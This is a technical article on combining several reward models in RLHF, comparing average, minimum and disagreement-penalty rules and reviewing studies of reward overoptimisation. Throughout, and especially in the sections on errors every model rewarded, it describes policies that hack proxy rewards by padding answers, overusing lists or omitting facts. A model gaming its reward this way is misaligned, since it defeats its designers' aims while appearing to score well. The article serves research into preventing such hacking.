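# Worst-case and average-case reward objectives: how each withstands errors in the reward

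## Reward models, their errors and the rules that combine them

Reward aggregation combines several reward signals into one number for training an AI system. Language models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a scoring process gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The true reward of an output is how well it meets the designers' aims, which training cannot observe. Training instead optimises a proxy reward, a measurable signal such as a second network's prediction of which answer people would prefer. Misspecification is any difference between the proxy and the true reward, whether from noise, a consistent bias or a consideration the designers left out.

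Designers with several proxies need an aggregation rule, a function that combines them into one quantity to optimise. An average-case objective adds or averages the proxies' scores. A worst-case objective, also called maximin, uses only the lowest score. Optimisation tends to find outputs that a proxy overrates, and the choice of rule affects which of those outputs it can find.

### From comparisons to scores

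A reward model is a network that has learned from human or AI judgements to score outputs. Its builders usually start from a pretrained language model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, removed the layer that predicts words and put in one that returns a single number. The training data are comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to a prompt x and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores r:

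P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score for that prompt doesn't change the quality of the fit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each reward model therefore has an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and that the lowest score among several models is meaningless until those constants are fixed. They fixed them by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero.

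People's choices can mislead a reward model. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a player in the video game Montezuma's Revenge who must climb a ladder to reach a key. People who compared short clips of play favoured those in which the player got closer to the key, the reward model assigned reward to the ladder itself, and the trained player stopped at the top rung. The notes also give a toy version with an intermediate state, where the reward is -1 per step, and a final state with a large reward. If the proxy assigns the intermediate state even a twentieth of the final reward, the best policy under the proxy can be to stay there forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

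*CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift to generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) surveys methods that score an answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Rubrics make the aggregation problem more visible because each criterion can supply its own reward.

### Optimising a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the probabilities with which the model produces its responses. Those probabilities are the model's policy, and the policy before optimisation is the reference policy, π_ref. KL divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from it, as the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over outputs y drawn from π. For best-of-n the usual figure is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes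 to about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. (Strictly, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, this is an upper bound.)

In reinforcement learning the designers normally subtract a charge for distance and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

The policy that solves this problem gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). The exponential can greatly increase the probability of rare outputs. If the reference policy produces an output 2% of the time and that output scores 0.2 above everything else, then with λ = 0.05 its weight grows by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the optimised policy produces it 53% of the time.

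Selecting the output with the highest proxy score tends to select an overrated one. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an output's expected true reward as its proxy score times Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)), which here is one half. The best of 100 draws has an average proxy score of 3.55, of which half is true reward and half is noise. Picking the maximum creates this bias, since the noise averages zero before selection. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its general size as the product of the share of measured variance that is noise, the spread of the scores, and a factor that grows with the number of candidates.

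The same arithmetic shows the basic reason to use more than one reward model. Averaging three models with independent errors cuts the noise variance to a third. The best of 100 then has a true reward of 2.17, and the overestimate shrinks to 0.72. If all three models make the same errors, averaging gains nothing.

With normal noise of this kind, more search still improves the true reward, but by less than the proxy suggests. The true reward falls only when there are errors of another kind, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may reward length itself, and a strong enough search will find answers that are far too long to be good. High overall accuracy does little to prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs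 a model with two common outputs, which the proxy ranks correctly, and a third that appears 2% of the time and has the lowest true value but the highest proxy reward. The proxy looks informative on ordinary samples, but optimising it favours the rare output.

Choosing less greedily helps somewhat. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, drew at random from 75 candidates, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. Favoring high scores very strongly led to choosing candidates whose scores were overestimates, while favoring them only slightly wasted the information in the scores. No single setting was best on both task completion and safety violations under every type of error.

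### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking is optimisation that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

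J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ is an improvement by the proxy and a loss by the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe in this sense. A proxy that pays for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

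Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), every pair of rewards counts as hackable under their 2022 definition unless one reward is constant or both rank every policy alike. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this rules out practically every useful proxy. Its own definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates in symbols, applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Hacking occurs only if the proxy's best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. This definition is meant to test whether full optimisation leaves the designers worse off than not optimising, whereas the 2022 definition tests whether any harmful trade exists.

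In measurements of overoptimisation, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls as optimisation of the proxy continues. Human labels were too expensive for Gao and colleagues to trace that curve, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n, which peaks at d = a/(2b), and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and the true reward kept rising for longer. The two methods increased KL divergence at very different rates, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation.

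Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and added the amount of training data as a variable. The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. More data therefore improves the result slowly, which is one reason to ask what better aggregation can do.

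### What the signals stand for

The same formula can combine very different things, and a low score means something different in each case.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all estimate the same reward. When one model scores an output far below the rest, either that model is wrong or the others are. An uncertainty set is a collection of reward functions, any of which might be the true one as far as the designer knows. A low score from one of these functions measures how bad the output would be if that function were the true one, so it need not be an error.

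Rewards can also be given for the successive steps of one piece of work, such as the lines of a proof. Reinforcement learning conventionally adds these rewards, often discounting later steps, although one false line can invalidate an otherwise sound proof. Finally, rewards can measure different objectives, such as correctness, safety and correct formatting. The designers want all of them, so a low score on any one is a real shortfall if the scorer is accurate. Averaging lets a high score on one objective offset a failure on another. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) calls this constraint neglect.

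### The basic rules

Let r₁, …, rₖ be the k signals for one output.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₖ) |
| Soft minimum | −(1/β) · log[(e^(−βr₁) + … + e^(−βrₖ))/k] |

The mean is a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1/k. The soft minimum runs between the mean and the minimum, and β > 0 sets how much the lowest score counts. To see the upper end, call the lowest score m and take it out of the logarithm:

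soft minimum = m − (1/β) · log[(e^(−β(r₁−m)) + … + e^(−β(rₖ−m)))/k]

Each exponential is at most 1 and the one for the lowest score is exactly 1, so the average in the brackets lies between 1/k and 1. The soft minimum therefore lies between m and m + (log k)/β, and it approaches m as β grows.

For small β, replace e^(−βr) by 1 − βr + β²r²/2. With μ for the mean of the signals and s² for their variance (dividing by k), the average of the exponentials is about 1 − βμ + β²(μ² + s²)/2. Its logarithm is about −βμ + β²s²/2, and so

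soft minimum ≈ μ − (β/2)s²

which tends to the mean as β goes to 0. A mild soft minimum is thus close to an average with a penalty for disagreement. The approximation fails once β·s is large. For scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 and β = 2, the soft minimum is 0.34 while the approximation gives 0.004, lower than any of the three scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show the same drop below the lowest score when β is large. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of the further terms that it leaves out. (They write β for what is 1/β here.)

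They also derive the soft minimum from an imaginary opponent, who chooses weights for the signals to minimize the weighted average reward plus a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from equal weights. A large β makes the penalty so small that almost all the weight goes to the lowest score, while a β near 0 makes it so large that the weights stay almost equal and the result is close to the mean. Before the formula was used on reward models, *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) applied the same family to the losses on individual training examples.

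A minimum over several rewards can be taken before or after averaging over the policy's outputs, and the order can change which policy scores higher. Coste and colleagues take it for each output, so that training maximises E[min rᵢ(x, y)]. One can instead average each reward over everything the policy produces and take the lowest average, min E[rᵢ(x, y)]. Suppose there are two rewards, and the possible outputs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). A policy that tosses a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages 0.5 on each reward, so by the lowest average it beats a policy that always gives (0.4, 0.4). It loses by the output-by-output minimum, because it scores 0 every time and the other policy scores 0.4. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats the same distinction for non-linear rules in general, and *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the two orders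 agree for linear rules, such as sums and averages. The output-by-output minimum suits cases where each answer has to be acceptable by itself. The lowest average suits an uncertainty set, where one candidate reward is true throughout and the designer cares about the policy's total.

### Four outputs and three reward models

Three reward models score four possible answers to one prompt. The table includes the true rewards for reference, but only the scores are available during training.

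| Output | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.63 | 0.0 |

The minimum ranks A and B correctly, but the mean does not, because Model 3's score of 2.0 for B is high enough to lift B's mean above A's. For A and D, the mean gives the correct ranking. The minimum puts D below A, even though D is the best of the four answers, because Model 3 gives it a zero. Using the minimum therefore protects against one model that scores an answer too high, but leaves the result vulnerable to one that scores it too low.

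In this example, no value of β makes the soft minimum get both comparisons right. It ranks D above A only when β is below about 0.33, and A above B only when β is above about 0.50. At β = 0.4, it scores B at 0.63, A at 0.60 and D at 0.59, so it gets both comparisons wrong.

The units of the scores also matter. If all of Model 3's scores are divided by 10, A has a higher mean than B (0.39 against 0.17) and B has a higher minimum than A (0.10 against 0.07). Both comparisons are reversed, though no model has changed its ranking of the outputs. This is why Montero and colleagues standardise each reward before combining them. Adding 1 to all of Model 3's original scores instead raises every mean by 1/3, so the order by mean stays the same, but D's minimum rises from 0.0 to 0.9, the highest of the four. Such a shift also affects a soft minimum, by an amount that depends on β. Bradley–Terry training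 does not fix the constant added to each model's scores, so without a convention like the one in *Helping or Herding?*, an arbitrary offset from training can determine which output has the highest minimum.

Output C wins under both rules, with a true reward of 0.1. All three models overrate it, so the error is shared. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real example, a wordy reply that did not answer the question but that every model in their ensemble rated positively. Each model gives C a score 0.3 higher than A's, so any rule that rewards higher scores must rank C above A. A penalty for disagreement cannot reverse this, because the models disagree about C exactly as much as they do about A. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) stresses that training the models from different random seeds does not guarantee against such cases. The evidence for estimating the risk has to come from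 outside the ensemble.

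## Average, minimum and disagreement penalty across several reward models

Designers build an ensemble by fine-tuning several reward models, usually from the same pretrained language model and on the same comparisons. Each reward model scores every response the policy produces. A rule combines these scores into one number, which best-of-n or reinforcement learning uses in place of a single reward model's score.

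Coste and colleagues compared three rules in 2023: the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimisation) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R(x, y) = μ − λs²

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of the models' scores for the response, and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. The KL penalty has its own, separate coefficient. When λ = β/2, the formula is the same as the approximation to a mild soft minimum.

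Suppose four of five reward models score a response at 0 and the fifth scores it at h. The mean is h/5 and the variance is 4h²/25, so subtracting the variance with weight λ = 0.5 gives a penalised score of h/5 − 0.08h².

| Fifth model's score | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| −2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

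As a policy finds responses that one faulty model overrates more and more, the mean keeps rising, but the minimum doesn't rise at all. With the variance penalty, the score rises by at most 0.125, and once the fifth model's score passes 2.5, the response ranks below one that all five models score at 0. In the last row, the fifth model wrongly scores a good response too low. The minimum falls by the full error and the mean by a fifth of it, while the variance-penalized score falls by twice as much as the mean.

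The variance penalty counts deviations in both directions, so it can't distinguish an overrated response from an underrated one. With λ = 0.5, answers A, B and D from the earlier example score 0.60, 0.39 and 0.53. This correctly ranks A above B but wrongly ranks A above D, the best of the four. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

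Coste and colleagues justify the minimum by noting that it overestimates a response's reward only if every model does. This holds for each response separately, provided that all the models' scores have the same zero point.

### The arbitrary constant for each prompt

Bradley–Terry training gives no such guarantee, because it leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for each prompt.

If two models score response P at 1 and 0, and response Q at 0 and 1, P and Q tie under all three rules. Adding 1 to all the second model's scores for this prompt, a change that no comparison between responses could detect, gives P scores of 1 and 1 and Q scores of 0 and 2. Their means still tie, but P's minimum is 1 and Q's is 0, while P's variance is 0 and Q's is 1. The minimum and the disagreement penalty now both favor P, for reasons unrelated to quality. If one of five models has a low enough constant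 added to its scores for a prompt, it scores every response lower than the other four do, so the minimum is always that model's score. Which model this is can change from prompt to prompt.

With the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add to fix these constants, training minimises the following for a preferred response with score r⁺ and a rejected one with score r⁻:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

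with η = 0.01 for both of their tasks that use comparisons. The left-hand term depends only on the difference between the scores and the right-hand term only on their sum. Training can therefore bring the sum to zero without changing the difference, so that a pair 2 points apart ends up at +1 and −1. Every model then measures from the midpoint of the same pair. The penalty acts on training prompts only, and on new ones the designers rely on the networks to generalise the convention. Reward models that learn from labels on single outputs, such as "factually consistent" or "inconsistent", don't need the correction, since each label fixes a level as well as a difference.

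Coste and colleagues describe no such step. Their models shared a starting network, data and settings, so their constants may have been close, but the method did not ensure this. The same problem arises in a later method for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. That method, from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), subtracts a baseline for each prompt before taking a minimum.

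### Five seeds and a stand-in for the truth

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers kept these labels in one version of the data and flipped 25% of them in another, because human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons.

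They trained five proxies on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They then optimised the policy separately with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4), and with 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes many small updates to the policy. They limited n because generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

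With clean labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all avoided overoptimisation under best-of-n, and their gold reward was up to about 30% higher than that of the average single reward model. With noisy labels the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean overoptimised, with its gold reward falling as n grew. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no decline.

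The gap between the rules looks smaller in the win rates from the same runs. Coste and colleagues compared each method's final responses with those of the single reward models, prompt by prompt. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the mean won 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%, each with a standard deviation of around 1 point. Most of the benefit in that setting came from having five models, and the choice of rule added very little.

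The differences between the rules were clearer under PPO. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against a single model, barely better than chance, while the minimum won 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. With the largest proxies, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. This is likely because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the reference policy already produces, whereas PPO can make a rare, overrated kind of response common.

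Under PPO without a KL penalty, overoptimisation still lowered the gold reward with the minimum and the variance penalty, though by less than with the other methods. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the decline without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which did reduce performance. With noisy labels, the best penalty for the mean was 0.1. When Coste and colleagues extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' performance stayed stable.

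The variance among the ensemble's scores supports the explanation that policies exploit individual models. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 as PPO optimised the mean, as one would expect if the policy were finding responses that some models score too highly. Under the variance penalty, it rose by about 20%. Changing the strength of the penalty within a reasonable range made little difference. Four models did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

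A reward model's validation loss, its error on comparisons held back from training, did not predict how it would behave under optimisation. Optimising against the reward model with the highest loss did not cause overoptimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did. Designers therefore can't use validation loss to choose a safe reward model in advance, which is one reason to use several.

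In the sample answers, the variance penalty removed padding but did not give the small policy knowledge it lacked. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was a major hub until it ran out of space. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter, tidier answer, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and to the south.

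### Twenty-five reward models trained on human judgements

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar test later in 2023 and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Their three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. Human annotators provided the labels.

They also varied the ensemble's diversity. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, with a different seed each time, to get 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretraining-seed" ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a "fine-tuning-seed" ensemble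 combined five from the same pretrained model, as in Coste and colleagues' design.

All 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once one of them selected the responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the scoring model had a different pretraining seed, but only about a tenth when it had the same seed. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run.

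For best-of-n, the researchers drew 64 responses for TL;DR and 32 for the assistant task. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen response beat one from the reference policy. These are its percentages for pretraining-seed ensembles, along with the average single model:

| Task and reward-model size | Single | Mean | Median | Mean − standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
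| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Assistant, 220M | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Assistant, 770M | 75.9 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Assistant, 3B | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum is inferior overall. In the table it beats the single model in every row but loses to the mean in all but one of the six. In that row, TL;DR with the smallest reward models, the minimum and the disagreement penalty both beat the mean, and the researchers suggest that variance among the models may be a bigger problem there. The gaps between rules are small, mostly 1 or 2 points, and switching between fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds as the source of diversity has an effect of about the same size. On TL;DR at the largest size,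 the mean of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble had a win rate of 87.3%, lower than the minimum of a pretraining-seed ensemble. On the assistant task its win rate was 80.5%, higher than the pretraining-seed minimum, so better diversity did not always make up for a worse rule.

They published reinforcement learning results for the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but not for the minimum. The conclusion about the minimum is therefore based on best-of-n sampling, where Coste and colleagues had also found little difference in win rates.

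Some of those reinforcement-learning runs show clear overoptimisation despite the ensemble. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the judge's average reward from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model. For the mean of a pretraining-seed ensemble, the reward fell from 1.75 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean made the fall larger, from 1.70 to 0.64. For the mean of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble, the reward fell from 1.50 to 0.04, slightly more than for the single model. With the largest reward models, the same change raised the reward in all of these cases.

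### Errors that every model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the optimised policies' outputs and found five changes that an ensemble did not prevent. The assistant wrote roughly half of its responses as lists, although only about 8% of responses in the human comparison data had that format, among preferred and rejected responses alike. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer errors for the reward model to detect.

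In most of these cases, the annotators' data showed the habit only faintly, if at all. For instance, preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. The reward models all extended that tendency in the same direction, to lengths well beyond those in their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

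These measurements used ensembles that averaged their models' scores. Only three of the five policies trained against a single reward model reached a rate near 50% for the list format, so taking the minimum score instead might have reduced its use. The minimum would have done much less to prevent the shortened news summaries, since training against any one of the five models produced them.

### Why the two studies disagree

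The studies disagree on whether ensembles stop overoptimisation and on whether taking the minimum across reward models is a good rule. Different features of the studies' designs are relevant to each disagreement.

Differences in labels and evaluators probably explain much of the disagreement about overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and to score the results. If that model had learned from human preferences to favour long answers, the experiment would treat length as true quality and couldn't identify padding as a hack. They also added errors by flipping labels at random, which favours no particular kind of response. Human annotators make consistent errors as well, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn the same bias. The synthetic test therefore had a larger share of errors that vary between models, the kind an ensemble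 can detect.

Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate. They therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still did better than single models, but there was more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. The original judge had understated the reward hacking, and correcting for this widens the gap between their results and those of Coste and colleagues.

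Differences in ensemble diversity can't explain the gap in results. Coste and colleagues reported better results than the later study, even though the models in each of their ensembles differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and the later study found that kind of ensemble less effective.

Training length could be part of the explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning roughly to convergence at each KL penalty, for 20,000 steps on the two tasks with comparison data. They point out that tracking reward against KL divergence during a single run, as Coste and colleagues did, can measure a policy before it has fully exploited the reward at a given divergence. The stable 10,000-step runs suggest that training length is not the full explanation, though a step may not represent the same amount of optimisation in both set-ups.

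The dispute over the minimum has more to do with how extensive the search is and how noisy the reward models are. Drawing 32 or 64 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 2.5 or 3.2, compared with the 8.4 that Coste and colleagues reached. Such a light search seldom finds the extreme errors that a minimum guards against, so the disadvantage of ignoring four of the five scores is more visible. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, their mean has a fifth of a single model's error variance, while their minimum has about 45% of it. The minimum also shifts every score down by the same amount, which doesn't affect the ranking, so in this case it is a noisier way to rank responses. The minimum is useful when one model is badly wrong about a response that the policy can find, and there were many more chances for that in the experiment with 25% noise,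 small proxies and 12,500 samples.

This account also fits the one row where the minimum beat the mean, since the smallest reward models were the noisiest. But neither group tested the other's conditions, so the account remains an inference from two separate sets of results.

Hahami and colleagues propose another explanation, that the minimum performs poorly when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. The published results don't fit the similarity part well. With the largest reward models on TL;DR, the minimum trailed the mean by 1.7 points in the more diverse pretraining-seed ensemble and by only 0.5 in the fine-tuning-seed ensemble. On the assistant task, the gaps were 2.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. This is expected, because the minimum is close to the mean when the models agree closely.

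*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* takes Coste and colleagues' result as a reason not to treat the mean as the only correct rule, because each rule is exposed to different parts of the models' joint error. Explaining this requires a theory of how those errors correlate.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models need roughly five times the memory and computation of one, and training must keep them all available alongside the policy. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this memory requirement as a reason to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Other researchers kept the ensemble but had its models share most of their parts.

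A multi-head reward model has one network body, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and several small output layers, called heads, that each compute a score from that list. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a body of 1.3 billion parameters with three heads and used the minimum of the heads' scores. A gold model with 6.7 billion parameters supplied the true reward. Over 15 passes through the data, PPO with the multi-head model reached a gold reward similar to that of PPO with three separate reward models, and avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model. The multi-head model was trained for one pass through the comparisons, while each separate model was trained for three.

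Ahmed and colleagues settled on three members partly because they read Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three and four. Ahmed and colleagues' own tests suggested that three heads might be best for their design, with more heads adding noise rather than useful variety. Their comparison used the minimum throughout, so it provides little evidence on whether the rules would rank in the same order with heads as with separate models.

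Heads can be extremely small. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten heads on a single 2-billion-parameter model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and used the variance of their scores to measure uncertainty. Each head computes wᵢ · f(x, y), so two heads can differ only by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · f(x, y). If the shared body represents a padded answer and a full one in the same way, every head gives both answers the same score, and the heads don't disagree about which is better. Eisenstein and colleagues' results make this a serious worry, because even entire networks overrated each other's selections when they shared a pretraining run. Ahmed and colleagues' match with a full ensemble is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because their separate reward models also shared a pretrained model.

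Weight averaging reduces the compute needed further by merging the networks into one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes m reward models with parameters φ₁, …, φₘ and averages them into a single model with parameters (φ₁ + … + φₘ)/m. During policy training, the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks usually produces nonsense, because the networks compute non-linear functions. It works here because the models start from the same pretrained network and stay close enough together during fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues checked this by mixing two models' parameters, and found that a mixture was at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. To make the models differ while keeping them close enough to average, they varied the data order, learning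 rate and dropout rate, and in one version started from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model, as judged by a stand-in for human preference on summarisation tasks. Merging more models, up to ten, raised the peak reward and delayed its collapse, but reward hacking still appeared later in training. The 79.4% is not comparable with the win rates in the table above, which were measured against the policy before any optimisation.

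Ramé and colleagues claim that averaging the parameters of several reward models handles wrong labels better than an ordinary ensemble, which averages their scores. Each reward model memorises some of the mislabelled examples, and averaging scores keeps what the models have memorised. They argue that averaging parameters mainly preserves the features that all the runs learned and weakens what each run memorised individually. If that's right, averaging parameters deals with part of the problem that led Coste and colleagues to the conservative rules.

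A merged model, however, gives only one score, so designers cannot take a minimum or penalise disagreement. They also cannot merge models with different pretraining seeds, because the merged model loses accuracy unless the networks share a pretrained starting point. This rules out the kind of diversity that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. Weight averaging would also tend to preserve any habit that every run learns, such as rewarding length.

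### Repeated training and the size of the penalty

Coste and colleagues left open whether their gains would last if designers kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Each round produced a new reward model, and they tried using only the newest one, taking the mean or the minimum over all those so far, and averaging their weights. Unlike in an ensemble of five seeds trained on one dataset, the later models here were trained on responses from policies that had already begun to exploit the earlier ones.

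Retraining made the reward models more robust, although for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds. The researchers report that pooling the comparisons from every round worked far better than the other approaches they tried. Every design still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth round. Their policy had 410 million parameters, less than a third of the size of Coste and colleagues' policy, and their proxies started from networks of 70 million and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model again served as the true reward. The KL penalty was 0.0001, a hundredth of the level that Coste and colleagues needed to stop overoptimisation, so some remaining decline is not surprising.

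By then, other methods commonly used the conservative rules. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) implemented the minimum and the variance penalty and described them as the more effective choices. This agrees with Coste and colleagues but conflicts with the best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues.

Hahami and colleagues (2026) try to replace the tuning of λ with a formula, in a paper that contains no experiments. If the models' scores follow a normal distribution, and the designers are as cautious about reward errors as about departures from the reference policy, then λ should equal 1 divided by twice the KL penalty. The KL penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues gives λ = 50, but they set λ to 0.5 in their main best-of-n runs and to 0.1 when they measured disagreement under PPO. At λ = 50, a standard deviation of only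 0.2 among a response's scores would lower its combined score by 2 points, enough to outweigh most differences in quality on the scales in these experiments.

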